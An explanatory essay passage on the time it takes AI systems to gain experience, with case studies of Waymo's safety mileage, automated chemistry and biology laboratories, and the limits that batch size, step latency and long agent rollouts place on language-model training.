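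These figures are minimums because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known. But that rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer.

A large improvement is much easier to prove. If the cars prevented 80% of deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show it. Human drivers would have about six fatalities over that distance, and the cars one or two.

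### Learning to drive and proving it

The RAND calculation sets a minimum number of miles for showing that a car drives safely, but it does not limit how fast a car can learn. Even if a car were safer than human drivers on its first day, its developers would still need hundreds of millions of miles to prove this by counting deaths.

Learning can be faster because a car gets feedback from every mile, not only from fatal crashes. For example, it may have to brake hard, or it may wrongly predict that another driver will stop. A developer can correct such mistakes long before anyone dies from them.

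Changing the software, however, weakens the evidence that it is safe, because a different version drove the earlier miles. If every new version needed its own 275 million miles, testing each one would take 46 days even with 10,000 cars, and the tests would have to run one after another. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions, since each version alone has too little data, and evaluates new versions by other methods before release. The combined record is good evidence about the current version only if those evaluations catch new faults.

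### Fourteen years to the first million miles

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. By 2015, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained person ready to take over. Supervised cars drove another 6.1 million miles in 2019, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in February 2023 it announced its first million miles without a person at the wheel (Waymo, 2023).

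By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles in five US cities. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports growth of about 50 million miles a quarter. After taking about 14 years to reach its first million driverless miles, Waymo added the next 270 million in less than three and a half years.

Driving time alone explains little of the slow start. At RAND's pace, 55 cars could have driven 1.3 million miles in about 40 days, and Waymo's present fleet covers that distance in two and a half days. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat the slow start as a precedent for AI in other risky settings.

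But Google could not have put thousands of cars on the road in 2010. It had to build the sensors and software first, and California law required a trained driver in every test car. Developers also had good reason to be cautious. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, another robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

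The mileage suggests that most of the calendar time went into making the cars good enough for a large fleet, and relatively little into the driving itself. The two are hard to separate exactly, because engineers found some problems only by driving, and regulation and caution kept the fleet small while they fixed them.

Even now, the cars drive for only part of the day. Infobae reports a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles. At 50 million miles a quarter, each car averages about 137 miles a day, or 5.5 hours at 25 miles per hour. The true average is somewhat higher because the mileage figure leaves out some of the cities the fleet serves. Robotaxis have to charge and wait for customers, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

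### Waymo's crashes compared with people's

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments than human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

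Waymo's newer figures, up to June 2026, show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because these differences are large and the events are fairly common, detecting them clearly takes far fewer miles than detecting a small difference in deaths.

In a preprint for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, Teoh and colleagues independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Self-driving companies have had to report even trivial contacts, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human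 drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, although the sample there was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that empty robotaxis have nobody inside to injure. This must lower the injury count somewhat, but Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. Critics also object to comparing new cars full of sensors with old ones. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models.

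The evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes is therefore strong, at least on city streets without snow, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to RAND's 275 million, but they were not free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was fatally hit by another car, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths.

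Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since similar crashes cause both. But a rare software fault could cause a few very severe crashes without noticeably changing the injury rate.

### Simulating rare situations

A developer who has recorded a dangerous situation once can vary it thousands of times in a simulator. If a child ran out from behind a parked van, the developer can make the simulated child appear half a second later or make the road wet. The developer can then use these variations to train the driving software as well as test it.

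Waymo used this approach to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

But people caused these crashes, and software may fail in situations that people handle easily. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates ordinary traffic and unexpected dangers together. In about 6,000 runs over 936 hours, the driving program Autoware Universe crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average person.

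A program that crashes so often is easy to measure. One as safe as a person would need about 2,000 times as much simulated driving to produce as many crashes. To save time, a developer can simulate only the dangerous moments and multiply two numbers:

crashes per mile = how often the situation arises per mile × the share of cases in which the car crashes

If a situation arises once in 10 million miles and the car crashes in one of every 100 simulated versions, that situation adds one crash per billion miles. A simulator can quickly estimate how often the car crashes in the situation, provided that its simulated people behave like real ones. Data from real roads is needed to estimate how often the situation arises, and the total crash estimate omits any situation that nobody has recorded or imagined.

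### Testing in stages

Developers can also limit the danger by giving the cars more freedom step by step. Waymo drove millions of miles with trained people at the wheel before it removed them from a few cars, and it later expanded to more cities. Staff can also stage an emergency on a closed track, with a dummy in place of a pedestrian.

A small deployment can reveal only common faults. Waymo's cars drove 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. Even a perfect record over that distance would show, at 95% confidence, only that failures happen less often than once every 22,000 miles or so. Rarer faults appear when the fleet is larger and more people are exposed to them. Human supervisors also hide some of the evidence by taking over before a crash, so developers have to work out what the car would otherwise have done.

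New surroundings can also bring new faults. In May 2026, after years of driving in cities, Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction sites. More cars can shorten each stage, but the stages still come one after another.

### Learning from the whole fleet

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher K. Eric Drexler argued that AI developers should gather experience from many agents and learn from it centrally, instead of leaving each agent to learn from its own. For a fleet of cars, this could work as follows:

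1. A car records an unusual event and sends the recording to the developer.
2. The developer adds it to the training data, along with simulated variants.
3. The developer tests the retrained software on the new event and on older ones.
4. Every car in the fleet receives the new version.

A human driver would encounter an event that happens once in 10 million miles about once in twelve lifetimes of driving, while Waymo's fleet would encounter it about every two and a half weeks. When a person narrowly avoids a crash, usually only that person learns from it, but one car's mistake can be used to improve the software in every car in the fleet. Because the learning happens centrally, the developer can also test the updated software before putting it on the road.

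Much of the pooled experience is of little use for training, though. The thousandth quiet trip down the same street counts fully towards the safety statistics, but the software learns almost nothing new from it. Developers also have to find the important events among millions of ordinary miles, then retrain and test the software, so a lesson does not reach the fleet immediately.

Cars that share software also share its faults. All 4,000 copies of a program might misread the same new road sign, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. A careful developer would release an update to a few cars first, which is safer but slower.

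### Fifty hours of driving lessons

People learn to drive in tens of hours. A learner who drives for 50 hours at 25 miles per hour covers 1,250 miles. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million supervised miles in 2019, which would take 244,000 hours at that speed, nearly 5,000 times as long. The difference may make it seem that a competent machine should not need millions of miles.

As with chess, though, driving lessons build on a childhood of other experience. An eighteen-year-old already knows that a child may follow a ball rolling into the road. If we also count her roughly 100,000 waking hours, Waymo's total for 2019 is only about 2.4 times hers. The comparison is crude, since much of her childhood had nothing to do with traffic and Waymo also drove in other years, but her earlier experience accounts for a large part of the gap.

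Fifty hours is also only enough to get a licence. New drivers crash more often than experienced ones, and a short driving test cannot measure their risk of killing someone. Society accepts the test partly because it knows how dangerous human drivers are on average, from about three trillion miles of driving a year in the United States alone. A new driving program has no such record, so its developers would have to show that it was safe even if it learned to drive in fifty hours.

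## Automated laboratories and experiments that take their own time

It may take years to show that a fleet of cars rarely kills anyone, because fatal crashes are rare. A laboratory experiment gives a result every time, but the experimenter has to wait for a powder to react or cells to grow before there is anything to measure.

Engineers have built laboratories in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out day and night. They call these self-driving laboratories. Most of them repeat a loop like this:

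1. An algorithm proposes a batch of experiments, such as 16 mixtures of chemicals.
2. Robots weigh, mix and heat the ingredients, or do whatever else the recipe requires.
3. An instrument measures the results.
4. The algorithm updates its predictions and proposes the next batch.

The usual algorithm for steps 1 and 4 is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts how well each untried mixture would do and how uncertain that prediction is, and the algorithm then picks mixtures whose predictions are good or highly uncertain. This takes a computer little time, so the length of a round depends almost entirely on steps 2 and 3.

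### 688 experiments in eight days

In 2020 Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool presented a mobile robotic chemist, a robot arm on wheels that carried samples between instruments. It searched for a mixture that helps a solid catalyst produce hydrogen from water under light. According to Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*, the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, working for 172 of the 192 hours, or about 90% of the time. The best mixture produced hydrogen about six times as fast as a control mixture.

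The robot handled samples in batches of 16. Preparing a batch and shining light on it for an hour took 184 minutes. Measuring the hydrogen took another 232 minutes, so one round lasted about 7 hours, and 43 batches run one after another would have taken more than 12 days. The robot saved time by preparing one batch while the instruments worked on others, but this meant the algorithm had to choose each batch before it had the results of those still in progress.

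A person working by hand can do about two of these experiments a day. At five days a week, 688 experiments would take 16 months, about 60 times as long as the robot took. If the person works eight-hour days, the robot gains a factor of 3.8 by running around the clock and the remaining factor of 16 by handling many samples at once and overlapping the stages.

The Liverpool team described its system as up to 1,000 times faster than manual work, but that figure counts only the researcher's time. The group already had a semi-automated method that could do 1,000 experiments in 12 calendar days. At the pace of its eight-day search, the mobile robot would also need about 12 days. The mobile robot freed the researchers from loading samples and choosing batches, and its smaller batches gave the algorithm more chances to use what it had learned.

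### The A-Lab and its disputed discoveries

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, which have to spend hours in a furnace. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that the lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day. According to the corrected version of the paper, it made 36 of its 57 target compounds. Calculations had predicted that all 57 would be stable or nearly so.

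Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed the ingredients and loaded up to eight samples into one of four furnaces. The furnace warmed slowly to 300 °C over more than two hours so that phosphate ingredients could react before they evaporated. It then heated the samples faster to their final temperature, held them there for four hours and let them cool. The lab identified the product by X-ray diffraction, which shows how the atoms in a crystal are arranged from the way they scatter X-rays. Each scan took eight minutes. Even if the decisions and the robots' work had taken no time, a round would have taken more than six hours.

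If a recipe gave a poor yield, an algorithm proposed another. It recorded which ingredients had reacted with each other and skipped recipes that would only repeat a known failure, which could eliminate up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target. But 30 of the 36 successes came from the initial recipes, which the lab could try side by side. The later rounds improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the lab had not made at all before.

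The four-hour hold kept rounds short, but it probably caused some of the lab's failures. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets the lab failed to make. The researchers later ground up failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more of the targets.

The original A-Lab paper made a larger claim, reporting 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, according to Chemistry World. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, disputed that the lab had discovered any new materials. They found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In a disordered crystal, different kinds of atoms can share the same positions at random instead of each kind having its own. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets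 listed only ordered structures, so a known disordered compound could look like a new one.

Szymanski and colleagues explained in an *Author Correction* (2026) that "new" had meant new to the lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They checked the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, but found the other four inconclusive. In the corrected paper, they count a disordered version of a target as a success.

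The corrected paper still supports the claim that the lab can make a range of compounds quickly, but no longer the claim that it discovered them. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after the paper. Much of that delay was presumably waiting rather than work, but it shows how far checking can lag behind a lab this fast.

### Thirty-six thousand mixtures in six rounds

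OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a large language model, to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, analysed the results and wrote notes on what to try next.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that the lab tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another team had achieved.

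The mixtures usually had to incubate for 20 hours, so testing 36,000 of them one at a time would take about 82 years. Because hundreds of reactions fit on a plate, and many plates can incubate together, six rounds of incubation take only five days, or about 1/36 of six months.

Some of the extra time went into improving the experiment. In the first round, measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's staff changed several ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. They also bought chemicals that GPT-5 suggested, switched to a different DNA template and improved the bacterial extract. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. That is still 24 times as long as the incubation, so the lab could become much faster before the chemistry limited it.

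Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty told R&D World that people had chosen the problem and the overall direction of GPT-5's work. It is hard to tell how much the model learned from its own experiments. Before the fourth round, it gained access to the internet and to the other team's paper, and the new DNA template and extract came into use. Results then improved sharply, but any of these changes could have contributed. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the result covers one protein in one system and that people still had to improve the protocols and handle the chemicals.

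### What the acceleration factor measures

Researchers often compare self-driving laboratories by their acceleration factor,

AF = n_ref / n_AL

where n_AL is the number of experiments the learning algorithm needs to reach a chosen result, and n_ref is the number that some reference method needs. The reference is usually random search, which picks experiments without regard to earlier results. If random search needs 60 experiments and the algorithm needs 10, the acceleration factor is 6.

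That is also the median value across the published benchmarks that *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed. The values ranged from 1.3 to 100 and tended to be higher when the algorithm had more settings to adjust.

The acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, not time. Suppose each experiment takes a week. A laboratory that can run only one at a time needs 60 weeks for the random search and 10 weeks for the algorithm. A laboratory with room for 60 experiments can finish the random search in one week, because random choices don't depend on earlier results. If the algorithm chooses its 10 experiments one after another, it still takes 10 weeks there, ten times as long as the random search, despite its acceleration factor of 6.

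A high acceleration factor reduces E, the amount of experience needed in the two bounds on learning time. It does not shorten each round, and choosing experiments one by one can increase the number of rounds. Needing fewer experiments helps most when they are expensive or have to be run one after another on the same equipment.

The published values also need careful reading. Only 7 of the 33 cases that Adesiji and colleagues list come from new physical experiments. The rest replay old data or use computer models. The value of 100 comes from a simulated search, in which an algorithm took 100 steps to match the result of 10,000 random samples. In another case, the factor was 18 or 56, depending on which result the researchers chose as the target.

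Random search is also a weak baseline, since chemists don't normally choose experiments at random. Only two of the 33 cases compare the algorithm with a human, and both have a factor of 1.3. In one of them, an algorithm needed 10 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, while experts needed 13 or 14.

Another study in the review compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists trying to increase the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. The algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This suggests that algorithms help most when experiments are quick. If each experiment took a year, the chemists' higher early yields could matter more than the better conditions the algorithm eventually found.

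The newer protein experiment does not provide an acceleration factor, because its main comparison was with another team's best result, not with another way of choosing mixtures.

### Ten rounds of a two-week experiment

Biological experiments can take much longer than the ones above. *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes in good conditions, but many human cells in culture divide only about once a day. A laboratory mouse usually lives for two to three years. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival has to follow each patient for up to five years, and recruiting patients takes additional time.

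The table shows how long ten successive rounds of different experiments would take if the experimenter needed no time between them.

| Experiment | Time per round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Heating powders in the A-Lab | more than 6 hours, plus cooling | more than 2.5 days |
| Hydrogen production at Liverpool | 7 hours | 3 days |
| Cell-free protein synthesis | 20 hours | 8 days |
| Human cells over about 14 divisions | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
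| Mice followed for a whole lifetime | 2 to 3 years | 20 to 30 years |
| Patients followed for five years | 5 years | 50 years |

If a project using the two-week cell experiment needs 1,000 cultures, a laboratory with room for 100 can grow them in ten rounds and finish in 20 weeks. A laboratory with room for all 1,000 could finish in two weeks, but only if it chose every culture in advance. If the project needs ten rounds and each depends on the last, it takes R × L = 10 × 2 = 20 weeks, however many cultures the laboratory can grow at once.

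Working around the clock hardly helps here, because cells already grow at night and on weekends. A machine can save only the time between rounds. If people take a week to analyse each round and plan the next, the nine gaps bring the total to 29 weeks. A machine that did this work instantly would finish in 20 weeks, 1.45 times as fast.

Fewer rounds would shorten a slow experiment more than faster robots would, and better decisions could reduce the number of rounds. An experimenter who could reach the same result in five rounds would need only ten weeks. The number of rounds a problem requires is harder to estimate than the length of each round.

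### Shorter experiments and their risks

Extra equipment can shorten a round if samples are queuing for it, though it can't speed up the reaction itself. At Liverpool, the longest stage was measuring the hydrogen, which took an average of 14.5 minutes per sample. A second instrument would have cut the round from about 7 hours to 5.

A more sensitive instrument might also shorten the hour of light. In the Liverpool tests, the amount of hydrogen grew steadily with time, so researchers could have predicted a later measurement from an early one. But in a shorter test, a catalyst that started fast and soon wore out would look better than it was.

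Heat can also speed up a slow process. As a rule of thumb, many reactions go about twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming. A test at 40 °C above normal storage temperature would then run 16 times as fast, and could show in six and a half weeks how a product would age in two years. But the heat may also set off a reaction that would never happen on the shelf.

Smaller or simpler systems save time too. With a cell-free extract, experimenters don't have to grow new cells for each test, and a nematode worm lives for two or three weeks, about a fiftieth of a mouse's lifetime. But a drug that extends a worm's life may not extend a mouse's, let alone a person's.

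The protein experiment shows that even a small change in set-up can make results misleading. Ginkgo's robots tested most mixtures in tiny wells, because hundreds fit on one plate. Smith and colleagues then tried the best ones in larger tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The mixture with the lowest cost per gram in the tubes produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre there, but only 0.29 in the smallest wells. Ranking the mixtures only by yield in those wells would have put it last of the six top mixtures that the team lists.

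Medical researchers often measure a proxy that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. They may record whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long the patient lives. But a proxy can improve while the outcome gets worse. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. More patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

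Suppose 100 drug candidates include 10 that work. A quick proxy test passes 8 of those 10, but also 9 of the 90 that don't work. Only 17 candidates are left for the slow test, but fewer than half of them work, and two good drugs are lost. The problem can get worse over several rounds if an algorithm keeps improving the proxy result, because it may find candidates that do well on the proxy for reasons unrelated to the real outcome, much as a robot can learn movements that work only in its simulator.

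A slow test at the end can catch such mistakes. Ten two-week rounds with a proxy, followed by a one-year test of the real outcome, take 72 weeks, compared with 520 weeks for ten rounds of the one-year test. Even if the first six attempts failed the final test and the researchers started over each time, a successful seventh would finish after 504 weeks. An unreliable proxy can therefore still save time, as long as the slow test catches its mistakes and the failures harm nobody.

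## Language models and AI research, where digital experience still takes time

A language model learns from text, code and the results of running programs, which a computer can supply at any hour, so it doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. Arguments for a rapid takeoff depend heavily on this kind of learning, because AI companies do most of their research on computers and want to automate it. But digital experience still takes time, because training steps have to follow one another and an AI system that tests a program has to wait for it to finish.

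### How far larger batches shorten training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples and calculate the gradient, which is how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its average error on the batch. The training software then shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The next step starts from the new weights, so the steps must run one after another. Many chips can each run a copy of the model on part of the batch, so more copies allow a larger batch in the same time.

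A gradient from a small batch is noisy, because it depends on which examples happened to be in the batch. Doubling the batch halves the variance of this noise, so each step can be larger and more accurate. Once the gradient is nearly exact, further examples add almost nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the trade-off:

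(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

- S is the number of steps the model needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and S_min is the fewest it could need with unlimited batches.
- E is the number of examples it processes on the way, and E_min is the fewest it could need with very small batches.

The critical batch size is the minimum amount of training data (E_min) divided by the minimum number of training steps (S_min). Training at that size takes twice the minimum of each.

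Suppose a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, so its critical batch size is 1 million tokens. For the table, suppose also that the developer adds enough chips to keep every step at one second.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion | 30.6 hours |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion | 5.6 hours |
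| 2 million | 15,000 | 30 billion | 4.2 hours |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion | 3.1 hours |
| No limit | 10,000 | no limit | 2.8 hours |

Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 2 million tokens raises the data used beyond the minimum from 10 billion to 20 billion tokens, and cuts the steps beyond the minimum from 10,000 to 5,000. However many chips were used, training would take at least 2.8 hours unless each step became faster.

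The derivation uses simplifications that McCandlish and colleagues call unfounded, but they checked its predictions on eight tasks. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for recognising images to millions for playing Dota 2, and the predictions were right to within roughly a factor of ten. OpenAI Five learned 2.5 times as fast with a batch eight times as large, which fits the formula if the critical batch was about 2.2 times the smaller one. The critical batch size also rises during training. As a model improves, its remaining errors become harder to tell from noise, so averaging over more examples helps more.

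Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured it for language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) restates their fit as

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

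where D is the total number of training tokens. This gives about 390,000 tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for one on 152 billion. Ten times the data allows a batch only about three times as large, so the number of steps still grows about 3.4-fold. If the fit held for 10 trillion tokens, far beyond the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the batch could be about 30 million tokens and the run would take about 340,000 steps.

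### How short and how large one run can be

Each training step also takes a minimum amount of time. The computer has to work through a language model's layers in order, then back again to calculate the gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that each operation in this sequence takes at least 9 millionths of a second, including the time for chips to exchange results. Under their simplifying assumptions, a model with 100 layers needs 400 operations per step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

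Training a language model on 10 trillion tokens, in batches of 4 million, would take 2.5 million steps. At about 3.6 milliseconds per step, the run would last 2.5 hours. No developer could get near this speed today, because the many chips sharing each step would spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore ask how large a run can be if it has to finish in three months. They measure size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. With H100 chips, efficiency starts to fall at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times the largest run when they wrote. Beyond around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a run can't finish in three months however many chips the developer uses. The developer could run out of money first, since 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

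Shortening a run lowers these limits steeply, because in their formulas the largest possible run grows with the square of the time available. A shorter run has time for fewer steps and less data, and a model trained on less data should also be smaller. A developer who wanted to finish in nine days instead of three months could efficiently use only about a hundredth as much computation, around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was still roughly the size of the largest run at the time.

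These figures are rough because errors in the assumptions also get squared. The assumption about batch size matters most. If the critical batch grows as fast as researchers at DeepSeek reported, the efficient limit for a three-month run rises to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. A better training method could therefore speed up learning more than faster cables between the chips would.

### When waiting beats starting

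These limits don't prevent a developer from training a model for several years, but *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that doing so would be uneconomic. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier with worse equipment and methods.

If progress raises the useful computing per dollar at a continuous rate g, a developer who waits w years before a deadline T gets an amount proportional to

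e^(g × w) × (T − w)

This is largest when the run itself, T − w, lasts 1/g years. With hardware progress alone, Sevilla and colleagues put the longest sensible run at 3.6 years. Adding progress in algorithms reduced it to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets reduced it to 6.5 months. In a 2026 update to the report, they considered a developer who buys new chips during the run, which makes the optimum 10.2 months.

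Epoch AI, the research group that published the report, has since revised its estimate of the longest worthwhile training run, when both hardware and algorithms are improving, to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It estimates that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and that computing per dollar grows 1.35-fold. If the deadline is two years away, a developer who starts now gets 24 months of computing at today's value, while one who waits 15.4 months and trains for 8.6 gets the equivalent of about 52 months.

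Training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On that trend, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* finds that past runs exceeded only the shortest of the 2022 limits, but that the data do not support the underlying model. This is a reason to doubt that developers use the model's calculation to choose run lengths. The argument that very long runs waste money could still be right, but the exact number of months is less reliable.

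The sensible length of a training run also depends on how fast research moves. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from a 3-fold gain per year to a 9-fold gain, the same formula would give 4.8 months. Developers would then have a reason to use shorter runs, though each run would still have to take its steps in order.

### Learning from tasks that take hours

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from its scores. For an agent, a language model that can use tools and run programs, the loop looks roughly like this:

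1. Many copies of the agent attempt tasks, such as repairing faulty code.
2. A program or another model scores each attempt.
3. Training changes the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.
4. The copies start new attempts with the updated model.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most large systems still wait for a full batch of attempts before they update the model. A round therefore takes at least as long as its slowest attempt. An agent that spends a day on a task learns only at the end of that day whether its approach worked. The table shows how long 500 such rounds would take, excluding the time for scoring and updating the model.

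| Length of the slowest attempt | 500 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 2 hours | 42 days |
| 12 hours | 250 days |
| 1 day | 500 days |

If each attempt takes a day, 10,000 copies working in parallel gather 27 years of experience per round. But 500 rounds of training still take 500 days, so the extra copies shorten training only if they reduce the number of rounds.

A few slow attempts can hold up all the others. *Heddle* (2026) reports that, for a typical set of coding tasks, the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. A copy with a median attempt would therefore be working for less than a quarter of the round. Chips in a data centre can run day and night and still have a low duty cycle, as Google's robot arms did.

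Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *KLong* when they trained an agent to reproduce research papers. The agent had to read a paper, write the code and run the experiments. A complete attempt could take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for ordinary reinforcement learning, so they shortened the process in two ways.

The agent first learned by imitating thousands of recorded attempts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This raised its average score on a test of 20 papers from 38.6 to 55.9. It then trained by reinforcement learning with a time limit, for example two hours, that increased in stages. When the time ran out, another model scored whatever code the agent had written. This training added 6.7 points, for a final score of 62.6, while Claude scored 69.8.

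The time limit gave the agent feedback well before it could have finished a paper. But a half-finished attempt is an imperfect guide to the finished result. A careful plan that succeeds after ten hours may look worse than a hasty one after two, which is presumably one reason to lengthen the limit later. The training also improved the agent's results on other tasks, including repairing software. If skill on shorter tasks carries over well to longer ones, developers may not need many day-long attempts.

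Another way to save time is to update the model while some attempts are still running. *DORA* (2026) describes three versions of this:

- The system starts more attempts than it needs and drops the slowest. This risks losing the long attempts from which the model has most to learn.
- It pauses a long attempt when the model changes and lets the new version continue it.
- It keeps several versions of the model running, so that each attempt can finish with the version that began it. This is DORA's own method.

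In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), training moved on once 95% of the attempts were complete. The rest finished separately, and the model learned from them up to five updates later with no visible loss of performance.

Suppose day-long attempts are still useful when they are up to five updates old, but no older. The developer could then update the model every 4.8 hours, and 500 updates would take 100 days instead of 500, though no schedule could deliver the result of an attempt in less than a day. The true limit might be higher than five updates, since the experiment did not test where performance would begin to suffer. OpenAI Five learned noticeably worse when its data was only a few minutes old, so tolerance for old data seems to depend on the task and the training method.

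Faster models would shorten only part of the delay. If an agent's attempt takes eight hours of thinking at human speed and eight hours of running an experiment, a model that thinks 125 times as fast would finish in about eight hours and four minutes, about half the original time. After that, only a faster or smaller experiment would save much more time.

### 2,500 years of learning in a day

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated how quickly many copies of one language model could learn together. His essay, *What will GPT 2030 look like?*, projects trends in AI to the year 2030. The calculation goes as follows:

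1. The computing used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could have run the finished model for about 900 billion tokens. People think at roughly 500 tokens a minute, so this equals about 3,400 years of human thinking, day and night.
2. Training runs were growing. Steinhardt expected the computing for a leading model in 2030 to equal 1.8 million years of thinking, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million.
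3. If that training run lasted 1.2 years, the same chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed.
4. Rounded down to a million, the copies would gather a million days of experience each day. That is about 2,740 years, although he gives 2,500.

He reached a similar number of copies by estimating demand. If a service like ChatGPT had 250 million users a day, each requesting a few minutes' worth of text, its copies would also produce about a million days of experience daily.

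Steinhardt considers a million copies of a model that learn at human speed, without pause, and share everything they learn, so the speed factor, duty cycle and pooling efficiency in the first bound on learning time are all 1. Someone who practised for 4 hours a day would need about 16,400 years to match one day of the copies' learning. Steinhardt estimated that GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, could do about 125 years of learning a day.

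His estimate of the number of copies may be too low. He took the training time of 1.2 years from Sevilla and colleagues, but Epoch AI's newer figure is 8.6 months. A developer who fits the same amount of training into less time needs more chips, which could run about 2.5 million copies. Together they would gather nearly 6,900 years of experience a day.

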